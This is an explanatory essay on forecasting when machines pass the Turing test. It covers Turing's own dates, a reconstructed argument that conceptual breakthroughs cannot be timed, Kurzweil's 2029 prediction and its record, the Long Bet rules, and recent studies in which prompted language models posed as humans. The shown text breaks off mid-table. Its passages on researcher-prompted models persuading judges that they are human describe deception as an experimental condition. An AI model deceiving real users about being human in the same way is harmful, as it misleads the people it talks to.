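# Can the passing of the Turing test be forecast? The argument from unpredictable breakthroughs

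## The Turing test and the argument that its passing cannot be dated

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell the difference. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the same paper he forecast when a machine would pass, and others have made their own forecasts since.

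Some critics argue that nobody can justify a date for when a machine will pass the Turing test. They think a machine will pass only after someone has a new idea about intelligence, or perhaps about consciousness (subjective experience), and that nobody can predict when a new idea will arrive. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then usually trained further to converse, have now passed some versions of the test. HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* mentions the best-known case, a 2025 study at UC San Diego in which OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 passed. The critics' premises, which for decades rested mostly on intuition, can now be checked against what happened.

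### Turing's game

Turing began with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, points out that this comparison gives the game a scoring rule, which is that the machine has to fool interrogators as often as men do.

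Turing described more than one version of the test. Later in his paper the machine plays against a man, and Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players across the text. Most people now have in mind the three-party test, in which a judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and must say which is the human.

The judge may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, his imagined player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, wrong by a hundred. A machine could give itself away by being too accurate, so Turing expected it to make mistakes on purpose.

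Turing also conceded that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail the test. Copeland concludes that Turing intended success in the game to be sufficient for thinking, not a definition of it. Passing would therefore be good evidence of intelligence, but failing would be only weak evidence against it.

### Turing's two forecasts

In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would be good enough at the game that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would identify the players correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. The machine would then fool at least three interrogators in ten, which is a modest standard, since an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. People often mistake this forecast for the test's pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the five minutes and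 the 70 per cent as part of the forecast only, so anyone running a test can set them differently.

Turing thought that a storage capacity of a billion binary digits, about 125 megabytes, would be enough, and that engineers would probably supply it. The remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that pace for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage he had allowed. He took the fifty years as given and worked out the staff, so the calculation shows that he pictured the problem as a very large amount of familiar work, but it does not derive the date.

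Turing still wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. This plan does not require a theory of intelligence first, and Turing thought that the mysteries of consciousness did not need to be solved first either. In private he was less sure. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he came about as close as he ever did to the critics' worry, allowing that people might have enough storage "but just won't find an appropriate programme".

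Gonçalves doubts that Turing's fifty years were ever a practical forecast. He reads the game as a thought experiment, and the 30 per cent of wrong identifications as a rhetorical way of describing a culture in which talk of thinking machines has become ordinary. This reading has some support, since Turing's friend Robin Gandy recalled the paper as propaganda, written quickly and with enjoyment. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment, which suggests that he did mean it as a forecast.

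The second forecast came in a BBC radio discussion of January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to the published summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator of the earlier test and judges repeatedly, sometimes facing a real man. The machine passes if it takes in a "considerable proportion" of the jury. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, written for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports from the script of the broadcast that Turing thought it would be "at least 100 years" (2052 or later) before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred".

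Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing predicted a pass for around the year 2000. She is right if passing means succeeding under the 1952 conditions, because his 1950 prediction concerns only how often interrogators would be wrong after five minutes. Still, the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The 1950 game did not restrict the questions either, and a machine that fools three interrogators in ten surely has some chance of passing under the 1952 conditions. Perhaps the short session and the average interrogator mattered more to Turing than he said. Or perhaps he had become more careful, since a BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that the paper's poor reception was making him "excessively cautious". HowStuffWorks merges the two figures into "within 50 to 100 years", which turns Turing's minimum of 100 years into a maximum.

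Within two years, Turing gave dates at least half a century apart for games that he described in similar words. A date for "passing the Turing test" means little until someone specifies the judges, the length of the session and the passing score. Turing's earlier date was the end of the century. The programs entered at that time for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test, were nowhere near his standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fairly unsubtle questions exposed all of them.

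The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a machine would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070, a range that people often shorten to "around 2020". He later settled on 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a strict version of the test by the end of 2029.

### The breakthrough argument

The objection to dates like Kurzweil's turns on the notion of a conceptual breakthrough: a new idea that people could not have stated beforehand and that makes a previously unsolvable problem solvable. More computing power does not count as one, and neither does the gradual refinement of a known method. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

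1. Passing a proper Turing test takes human-level intelligence.
2. Building human-level intelligence takes a conceptual breakthrough about intelligence or, in a stronger version, about consciousness too.
3. Nobody can time a conceptual breakthrough.
4. So no date for the passing of the test is justified.

No known text states all four steps. The argument is reconstructed from several writers, each of whom holds part of it.

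John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gives the clearest statement of the middle of the argument in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an article for laypeople that he first wrote in 1998. He asks when machines will solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. A few people, he says, think this will take only more programs of the present kind and very large stores of facts. He reports that most researchers think the field still needs "new fundamental ideas", and "therefore it cannot be predicted" when machines will reach the human level. His answer does not mention consciousness. This inference assumes step 3, because the need for new ideas rules out a prediction only if nobody can predict new ideas.

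McCarthy was writing about human-level intelligence, not the Turing test, so his sentence bears on Kurzweil's date only when combined with step 1. He comes close to stating that step himself when he writes that a machine that passes "should certainly be considered intelligent", though he adds that a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. If passing takes human-level intelligence, the pass cannot come before the intelligence does, and someone who cannot date the intelligence has no basis for dating the pass. But McCarthy assumes a knowledgeable observer, and he warns that some people easily come to believe that "a rather dumb program" is intelligent. The word "proper" in step 1 stands for this condition, and much of the argument depends on it.

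McCarthy and Turing both thought the difficulty lay in programming rather than hardware. McCarthy thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". They differed over what was missing. In 1950 Turing was counting workers and days, and labour can be scheduled. McCarthy thought that nobody yet knew what to write. If so, neither more workers nor a faster machine would let anyone predict a date. The point about faster machines matters for Kurzweil, because his dates depend on extrapolation, which means extending a measured trend, such as computing power per dollar, into the future.

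In his essay for the bet, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, calls it "impossible to foresee when, or even if" a machine will fool a human judge. He lists being conscious among the things that make human conversation hard to imitate. He thus shares the argument's conclusion and a version of step 1, and he emphasizes experience, which McCarthy does not. Kapor thinks the date is unforeseeable because human conversation ranges over everything people can live through or imagine. He does not rely on step 3, and he has no general thesis about the timing of ideas.

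Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, states steps 2 and 3 together in his book *2062*. In the extract that Scroll.in published, he writes that machines need "various breakthroughs" to match humans and that it is "very hard to predict when breakthroughs will happen". He does not call prediction impossible, and he gives a rough estimate of at least half a century, perhaps a century or more. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves have defended step 2 at greater length, as has the physicist David Deutsch.

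These writers give the third step the least support, although it is the step that turns a claim about AI into a claim about forecasting. McCarthy leaves it unstated, Walsh makes a weaker version of it, and Kapor doesn't use it.

### Impossible, distant or undatable

Sceptics about the Turing test have drawn at least three different conclusions, often together. One is that no machine will ever pass. Another is that a machine may pass, but only in the far future. The third, which is the conclusion of the breakthrough argument, is that nobody can give a date, near or far.

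McCarthy, for example, held only the last, since he expected AI to succeed. He wrote of the idea of a machine that learns as a child does that "eventually, it will be made to work", and he was just as confident that programs would overcome their weakness at the board game Go. He also listed people who disagreed, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom he reports as saying that AI is impossible, and unnamed others who inferred that human-level AI is impossible because it had not arrived yet. Showing that it is impossible would take an argument about what machines cannot do, and a missing idea does not provide one, because people do find missing ideas.

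The premises also do not imply that passing the test is far off. If nobody can time a breakthrough, nobody can rule out that it comes next year. Unpredictability makes both earlier and later dates possible, but Walsh mentions only the later ones when he reasons that, since breakthroughs are hard to predict, human-level machines might take a century or more. He may still be right that several breakthroughs take longer than one, or that slow progress so far points to slow progress ahead. But those are arguments from difficulty, and they need separate evidence about how fast such ideas tend to arrive, which step 3, taken strictly, rules out.

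Kapor's essay contains all three conclusions. The phrase "or even if" allows that a pass may be impossible. Elsewhere he finds it hard to believe that a machine will succeed "within our lifespan", which is a claim about how far off a pass is. To bet against a pass by 2029 at even odds, he needed only to believe that it was less likely than not. But that belief is still an estimate of timing, and the breakthrough argument cannot support it. If the argument is sound, it undermines sceptical dates as much as hopeful ones, including Walsh's half-century and Turing's hundred years.

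Which forecasts the argument rules out depends on what step 4 means by a date. In 1990, Kurzweil gave a fifty-year range for the passing of the test. If step 3 means only that nobody can name the year of a breakthrough, the argument doesn't rule out such a range. To rule it out, critics have to claim that nobody can give even a rough range, which is a much stronger claim about human foresight.

The three conclusions also differ in whether a machine's passing the test would refute them. A single pass refutes the claim that passing that version of the test is impossible, and an early pass refutes the claim that success is far off. Neither refutes the claim that the date was unknowable, because an event can happen even if nobody could have predicted when. To show that the breakthrough argument fails, one has to find the faulty premise. Perhaps machines passed without human-level intelligence,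 or engineers succeeded by enlarging and refining what they already had. Perhaps somebody predicted the date for good reasons.

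## How Kurzweil arrived at his dates

Ray Kurzweil has been predicting since 1990 when a computer will pass the Turing test, and few forecasters have explained their reasons at such length. If anyone predicted the date for good reasons, he is the obvious candidate. He has changed the date only once, in the 1990s, but his stated reasons for it have changed considerably.

### From a fifty-year range to 2029

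Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, a short piece from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), denied that the event would fall on a single day. He described four levels:

- Level 1: programs arguably match people in narrow fields such as diagnosis or chess. He thought computers had got this far by 1990.
- Level 2: nobody doubts that computers match people in many such fields, and people rely on them. He expected this around the end of the century.
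- Level 3: a single system arguably passes the full test, and people argue about the method.
- Level 4: no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass.

Kurzweil placed level 4 "sometime between 2020 and 2070". People often shorten this to "around 2020", but that is the earliest date in his range, and the midpoint is 2045. He compared the range with Turing's forecast, which he took to mean success by 2000, fifty years after the 1950 paper. A pass between 2020 and 2070 would come 70 to 120 years after the paper, so Turing would be off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. Kurzweil thought this was not bad for such a long-range forecast and warned that his own might be no better. He gave no calculation for either end of the range, only a list of what a machine would need, such as advanced language understanding and vast stores of common sense.

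His forecast for level 3 is less well known and was fairly accurate. He expected the first reports between 2000 and 2010, from tests with naive judges and short sessions, followed by decades of controversy. The most famous report came in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman met the pass mark of a competition. Kurzweil was among those who rejected the result, according to the 2014 news story *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed*.

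By 1999 Kurzweil had narrowed the fifty-year range to a single deadline. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recalls that his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted a pass by 2029. Some secondary sources give 2019 instead. The online tracker AGIRecord, for example, lists the claim that computers "routinely pass the Turing Test" among his failed predictions for 2019. The 1999 book describes several future years, including 2019 and 2029, and the entry probably assigns a line about 2029 to 2019. Kurzweil bet money on 2029 three years after the book came out, which would be odd if he had just predicted 2019.

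He has kept to 2029 ever since. In 2012, after IBM's question-answering system Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he declined to bring the date forward, although he thought a Watson built for the Turing test would probably come close (passage reproduced on AZ Quotes). In 2024 he repeated the date for what he calls a valid test, one that a machine can pass only by mastering language and common sense as people do. By then other forecasters had moved towards his date. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which the combined forecast of AI experts put human-level machines around 2060. In May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was also 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026.

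Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls in the first ten years of the fifty-year range he gave in 1990. He dropped the other forty years because of a graph of computer prices.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a talk he gave in 1995, Kurzweil (2001) started from Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling every 18 months of the speed and memory that a given sum of money buys. He argued that the trend is much older than the microchip. If one plots every calculator and computer since the 1890 US census on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line, the points lie close to a line, from punched-card machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings since the early 1940s, or about one every twenty months.

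Kurzweil later called the general principle the law of accelerating returns. As he put it in 2024, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage.

Kurzweil's graph is his best answer to the breakthrough argument. Nobody in 1890 could have described a transistor, but if the graph is right, someone who extended the line from the early machines would have got the price of computing in 1995 roughly right. So people can sometimes forecast a quantity without forecasting the inventions that keep the trend going. It helps if many people are working on the problem and if one invention can replace another that fails to arrive.

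It is hard to know in advance which quantities will behave like this. In 2001 Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to human lifespan, writing that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions* (2022), points out that the gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was not accelerating. Luu complains that Kurzweil generally looks at the shape of a curve and ignores the mechanism behind it, and that he rounds the data up when they fall short. Luu criticizes his computing forecasts on the same grounds. Around 2001 Kurzweil was predicting that the doubling itself would speed up, while chip engineers widely expected the fast gains of those years to end soon, for physical reasons that undergraduates were already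 learning.

### The calculation of 2002

Kurzweil gave his fullest argument for 2029 in his essay for the bet with Kapor. It has parts on hardware, software, and the complexity of the brain.

For the hardware, he took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and supposed that each connection handles about 200 transactions a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

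He expected computers to reach this speed before 2020. All three inputs are rough, and nobody knows whether one transaction in the brain is equivalent to one operation in a computer. But because the forecast assumes exponential growth, even large errors in the inputs move the date relatively little. If computing per dollar doubles every *d* years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of *k* moves the date by only *d* × log₂ *k* years. Kurzweil now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. At that rate, underestimating the brain's speed tenfold makes the predicted date about four and a half years too early, and underestimating it a thousandfold makes it about thirteen years too early.

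The hardware did arrive late, at least at the price Kurzweil had in mind. In his 1999 book he predicted that a device costing about $6,000 in that year's money would match the brain's computing power by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro. A version costing over $10,000 performed about 11 trillion operations a second, which is about 1,800 times too slow (the post says about 1,000). This is a harsh comparison, since Kurzweil's graph shows only the best value on the market, but his own figures also show a slower trend than he had assumed. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year. Over eighteen years, that would multiply computing per dollar by about 260,000. In his 2024 book he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200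 times as much computing as in 2005. The shortfall is a factor of 23, or about six years of delay.

Six years is not much over such a span, and the hardware forecast held up for anyone with a large budget. Kurzweil mentions a 2023 Google Cloud system that ran about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, over a thousand times his figure for the brain.

Kurzweil knew that fast hardware alone would not enable a machine to hold a conversation. In the 1995 talk he had remarked that the slow computers of the 1950s and 1960s could already prove theorems and play respectable chess, but that for decades afterwards machines could not tell a dog from a cat. He proposed to develop the software by copying the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially and researchers had already modelled some regions of the brain in detail, so he expected them to understand its principles of operation within thirty years and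 to build machines on the same principles. Thirty years from 2002 is 2032, so the end of that period falls after the bet closes at the end of 2029.

The last part of the argument is meant to show that the brain is simple enough for this. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 750 million bytes, much of it repetitive. Kurzweil estimated that compression leaves only about 23 million bytes of useful design for the whole body, including the brain. That is about 184 million bits, less than a fifth of the storage Turing allowed for his machine in 1950.

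The estimate is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the brain's design is too big for people to grasp, but it leaves out a good deal. A genome works only inside a living cell, which supplies chemistry that the DNA does not specify, and an adult's conversation draws on decades of learning that is not in the DNA. Kapor had made the point about learning, and Kurzweil called it Kapor's most compelling argument. Kurzweil replied that machines would learn by dealing with people and by observing a massive quantity of human interaction over the web. This reply, made almost in passing, is closer to how language models learned to converse than anything he wrote about brain scanning.

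The genome figure also doesn't help predict the date. It limits how long the program needs to be, but a short program can take much longer to discover than a long one takes to write.

### Putting understanding on a curve

Kurzweil accepted much of step 2 of the breakthrough argument, which holds that human-level intelligence needs a conceptual breakthrough. In his reply to Kapor, he agreed that expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, had serious limits, and he was certain that a future AI would not use them. He thought that human intelligence rests mainly on pattern recognition, which needs "a completely different paradigm". He also agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought, and he named emotional intelligence as the main target for reverse-engineering the brain. He held that only the outward performance of consciousness mattered for the test. McCarthy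 could have accepted a good part of this, but not Kurzweil's conclusion that the missing knowledge would arrive on schedule.

There is a decent argument for this. A theorist who lacks an idea may not know where to look for it, but a brain scientist has a working example of intelligence to study. On this view, the principles of intelligence are already present in the evolved brain, so researchers only have to discover them, not invent them. How fast they can do that depends on their instruments, which improve at a measurable rate.

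Kurzweil could measure only how finely and how fast scanners record brain tissue, and how many brain regions researchers had modelled. To predict from these when we would understand the brain, he needed to know how much each improvement adds to our understanding, and he gave no figure for that. The number of modelled regions is the closest of these to a measure of understanding. But researchers tend to start with the regions that are easiest to model, so quick early progress is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

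Artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units, show the gap between mapping a system and understanding it. Their engineers can look up the exact strength of every connection and change it at will, which brain scientists cannot do. Yet Kurzweil himself writes that these networks tend to become a "black box", giving correct answers without being able to explain them, and that it remains to be seen how transparent researchers can make them. If a complete map does not bring understanding even of a network that people built, no one can predict from a graph of scanner resolution when scientists will understand the brain.

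Experts objected at the time, though usually on other grounds. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie reports that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the 2029 timeline highly unrealistic because nobody had more than the faintest idea how to reverse-engineer a brain or build such an AI. According to Rennie, Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would overcome the obstacles. The reply was weak, but so was the objection, since not knowing how to do something in 2010 didn't show how long it would take to find out. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test fifteen years later.

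Kurzweil also tried to chart progress as a whole. In 2002 he claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade, so that the next thirty years would bring as much change as 140 years at the 2002 rate. He seems to have reached 140 by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20 + 40 + 80. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 100. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed way to count paradigm shifts, so nobody can check whether their rate doubled.

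By 2024 Kurzweil was giving a different explanation of how machines would pass the test. He now credits connectionism, which trains neural networks on examples, and says one of its key advantages is that people can use it "to solve problems without understanding them". He says that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, told him in 1964 that adding more layers would overcome its limits, but that computers took another half century to become fast enough to make this practical. If that is right, the forecast needed only the trend in computing power, not the long argument about scanning and understanding the brain. Kurzweil kept the date at 2029 even though he had replaced its main supporting premise, which suggests that the date never depended much on that premise.

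In the same book, Kurzweil observes that recent breakthroughs surprised even experts and seemed to come suddenly, which is hard to reconcile with any smooth curve. His example is Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, who said in October 2014 that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research and was at least two decades away. The next month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil tells the story to show that people belittle an achievement once a machine has managed it. But it also shows that a leading expert failed to see a breakthrough one month ahead, so it supports step 3, the claim that nobody can time a breakthrough, better than it supports Kurzweil's own method.

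### How his other predictions turned out

Even if the argument for 2029 is flawed, Kurzweil's judgement may deserve trust because he has been right so often. IEEE Spectrum reports that he reviewed 108 of his 1999 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct" and only one plainly wrong. In another tally, he counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct. Kurzweil (2010) defends his record at length in *How My Predictions Are Faring*.

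Other people have graded Kurzweil's predictions less generously. In the most careful attempt, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), the AI forecasting researcher Stuart Armstrong split the 1999 book's picture of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers from online forums to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. According to his notes on the method, eighteen people volunteered and nine did the grading. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia also graded the predictions. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise on the predictions for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 graders, who made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

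| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 6% (including "partially correct") |
| Nine forum volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Luu went through a list of predictions on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy, and arrived at 7%.

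Gaps this wide come largely from differences in how people read the predictions. Kurzweil had written that displays in eyeglasses would project images into the wearer's eyes. When a blogger questioned this, he answered that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. Few readers in 1999 would have taken the sentence to mean only that some would exist.

Armstrong's percentages also need careful interpretation. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), he told graders to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have scored as true. The 2019 statement that graders rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil also followed some bold claims with safe ones, such as predicting intelligent roads for long-distance travel and then adding that local roads would still be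 conventional. Many other statements depended on the same trend in computing, so the 172 statements amount to far fewer independent trials. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, which is plausible for predictions this detailed, though nobody has worked out what the chance rate would be.

The decline between the two target years is probably real, since Armstrong used the same book and the same scale for both. The share of true or weakly true judgements fell from 42% to 24% when the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty. The Turing test prediction comes from the same book and has a horizon of thirty years, so on this record alone it was unlikely to come true. In its favour, a commenter on Armstrong's 2013 results noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he made his worst errors. Some of his software predictions, such as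 machine translation in everyday conversation, came true only just before 2019, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have made them by extending the trends of 1999.

### What one near-correct date can show

GPT-4.5 passed a three-party test in 2025, four years ahead of Kurzweil's date. His bet with Kapor, which uses a stricter test, remains open until the end of 2029. If 2029 turns out to be about right, how much credit should his method get?

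The closeness of Kurzweil's prediction is some evidence for his method, but not much. Someone who picked a year at random from the 1990 range, 2020 to 2070, would have had a one in five chance of landing between 2020 and 2030, within five years of the GPT-4.5 result. Even a method that never failed would therefore be only five times as likely as a random pick to come that close. Kurzweil also made so many dated predictions that a few would have come close by chance.

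Kurzweil looks better when compared with other experts. If the 2018 survey is representative, most of the field expected human-level machines some thirty years later than he did. He had also kept to his date for two decades while others thought it extreme. He may have seen something they missed, or he may just have been the most persistent optimist in a field where the optimists turned out to be right on this question. We cannot tell which from a single date, because both explanations lead to 2029.

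The steps behind the date are more informative, because Kurzweil's 2002 argument made separate predictions about hardware and about the brain. The computing power came a few years later and at a higher price than he expected. He expected an understanding of the brain to supply the software, but by his own later account the successful systems did without it. He thus had good grounds for predicting when the computing power would be available, but he never found a way to predict when a new idea would come. If machines could pass the test with more computing power and refinements of existing methods, his date was a reasonable forecast and the breakthrough argument fails at step 2. If they also needed a new idea, he was lucky that it came in time.

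## What counts as passing, and which versions machines have passed

Whether Kurzweil's forecast has already come true depends on which test he meant. The three-party test that GPT-4.5 passed and the test in his bet with Kapor differ in length, choice of judges, number of human competitors and scoring rule. Any of these differences can shift the date of passing by years.

### Four standards

Researchers still disagree about whether the five minutes in Turing's 1950 forecast are also part of his test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) says that he suggested this length for the test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) says that he never set a length, and Turing's text supports this. Like Copeland, Temtsin and colleagues compare the machine's score with that of a man imitating a woman, so there is no percentage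 for the machine to match until someone has also run the game with a man and a woman.

Most researchers use a simpler standard based on the win rate in the three-party test, which is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent, so a machine passes if its win rate is not reliably below that.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the Long Bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, which are the most detailed. A committee with one member for each bettor and a neutral third member appoints three judges and three human foils. The foils compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges must not know the foils, and any candidate may invent a life story. Each judge then labels each candidate human or machine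 and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), an open question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has the most demanding judges. "Long" means at least two hours of conversation. "Informed" means the judges and the human competitors all have expert knowledge of AI and the ways it fails, and "adversarial" means they all try in good faith to expose the machine. But the threshold is lenient. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human competitors, which is one competitor out of five.

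| Standard | Length | Judges | Humans per machine | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast | 5 minutes | Average interrogators | One | Judges wrong at least 30% of the time (a forecast, not a pass mark) |
| Three-party test | Usually 5 minutes, shared between two chats | Usually laypeople | One | Win rate not reliably below 50% |
| Long Bet | 2 hours per candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Three | Fools two of three judges and ranks level with or above two of three foils |
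| Metaculus | At least 2 hours | AI experts | Any number | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of the humans |

The committee for the Long Bet may choose experts as judges, but it does not have to. Turing, by contrast, said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines.

### The arithmetic of the Long Bet

Suppose that each judge in the Long Bet independently calls the computer human with probability *p*. The chance that it fools at least two of the three is

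3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

This comes to 0.22 when *p* is 0.3, 0.50 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.82 when *p* is 0.73. A vote among three judges therefore lowers a weak machine's chance of passing and raises a strong one's. In practice the judges would not be fully independent, because they interview the same computer and may notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, the chance would be *p*.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent cannot be used as *p* in this formula, so the resulting 82 per cent chance of fooling enough judges is not a valid estimate. In a three-party test the judge has to choose one of two candidates, so the machine is more likely to win when the human makes a poor impression. In the Long Bet the judge gives a separate verdict on each candidate and may call all four human, or none. A machine with a win rate of 50 per cent could have a *p* of 0.9 with trusting judges and 0.3 with suspicious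 ones. If the judges assume that exactly one of the four is a machine and have no idea which, each picks the computer a quarter of the time. Then *p* is 0.75, and the computer fools at least two judges with probability 0.84.

The ranking test is harder. If the judges cannot tell the candidates apart and rank them at random, the computer passes in 56 per cent (9 in 16) of the possible rankings, which is more than half because ties count in its favour. A perfect imitator, or a fourth human in the computer's place, would therefore fail at least 44 per cent of the trials. Each session has at least three trials, and the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator's chance is at best 92 per cent if one pass is enough, and at best 18 per cent if it needs all three. Nobody can say how hard the bet is until the committee decides how many passes are required.

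A perfect imitator would be far more likely to pass under the Metaculus threshold. With three judges and five human competitors, it would pass about 93 per cent of the time if the judges ranked at random, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in fooling experts for two hours.

### Claims before 2025

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot whose claimed pass Kurzweil rejected in 2014, fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition with five-minute chats. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the organisers, from the University of Reading, mistakenly used Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse clumsy answers. Kurzweil had bet money that a machine would pass, so his rejection carries some weight. He posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) he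 expected a long period of dubious claims.

Language models did better, at first in a two-party version of the test, in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran a public online game and analysed 4,730 rounds. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in half of 855 games when it had the best prompt (the written instructions a model receives beforehand), and in 6 per cent of games when it had the worst. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues note in *Who are you?* (2026) that real people convinced the judges 66 per cent of the time, still more often than GPT-4. In another online game, *Human or Not?*, over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognised bots 60 per cent of the time.

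The next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), had 500 participants and five-minute chats. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, and the figure was 77 per cent in a follow-up with the newer GPT-4o. The two-party format is lenient, though, because judges have no human to compare the machine against and have to rely on a general idea of how people write. A judge who tends to call everyone human will also pass machines.

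### The three-party study

Jones and Bergen then moved to the three-party test. They released their first results in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and published the full study in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness.

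The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the judge had to decide which was the human, rate their confidence and give a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it the game's instructions and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt. They later ran 396 games of a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific, using GPT-5 in place of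 GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
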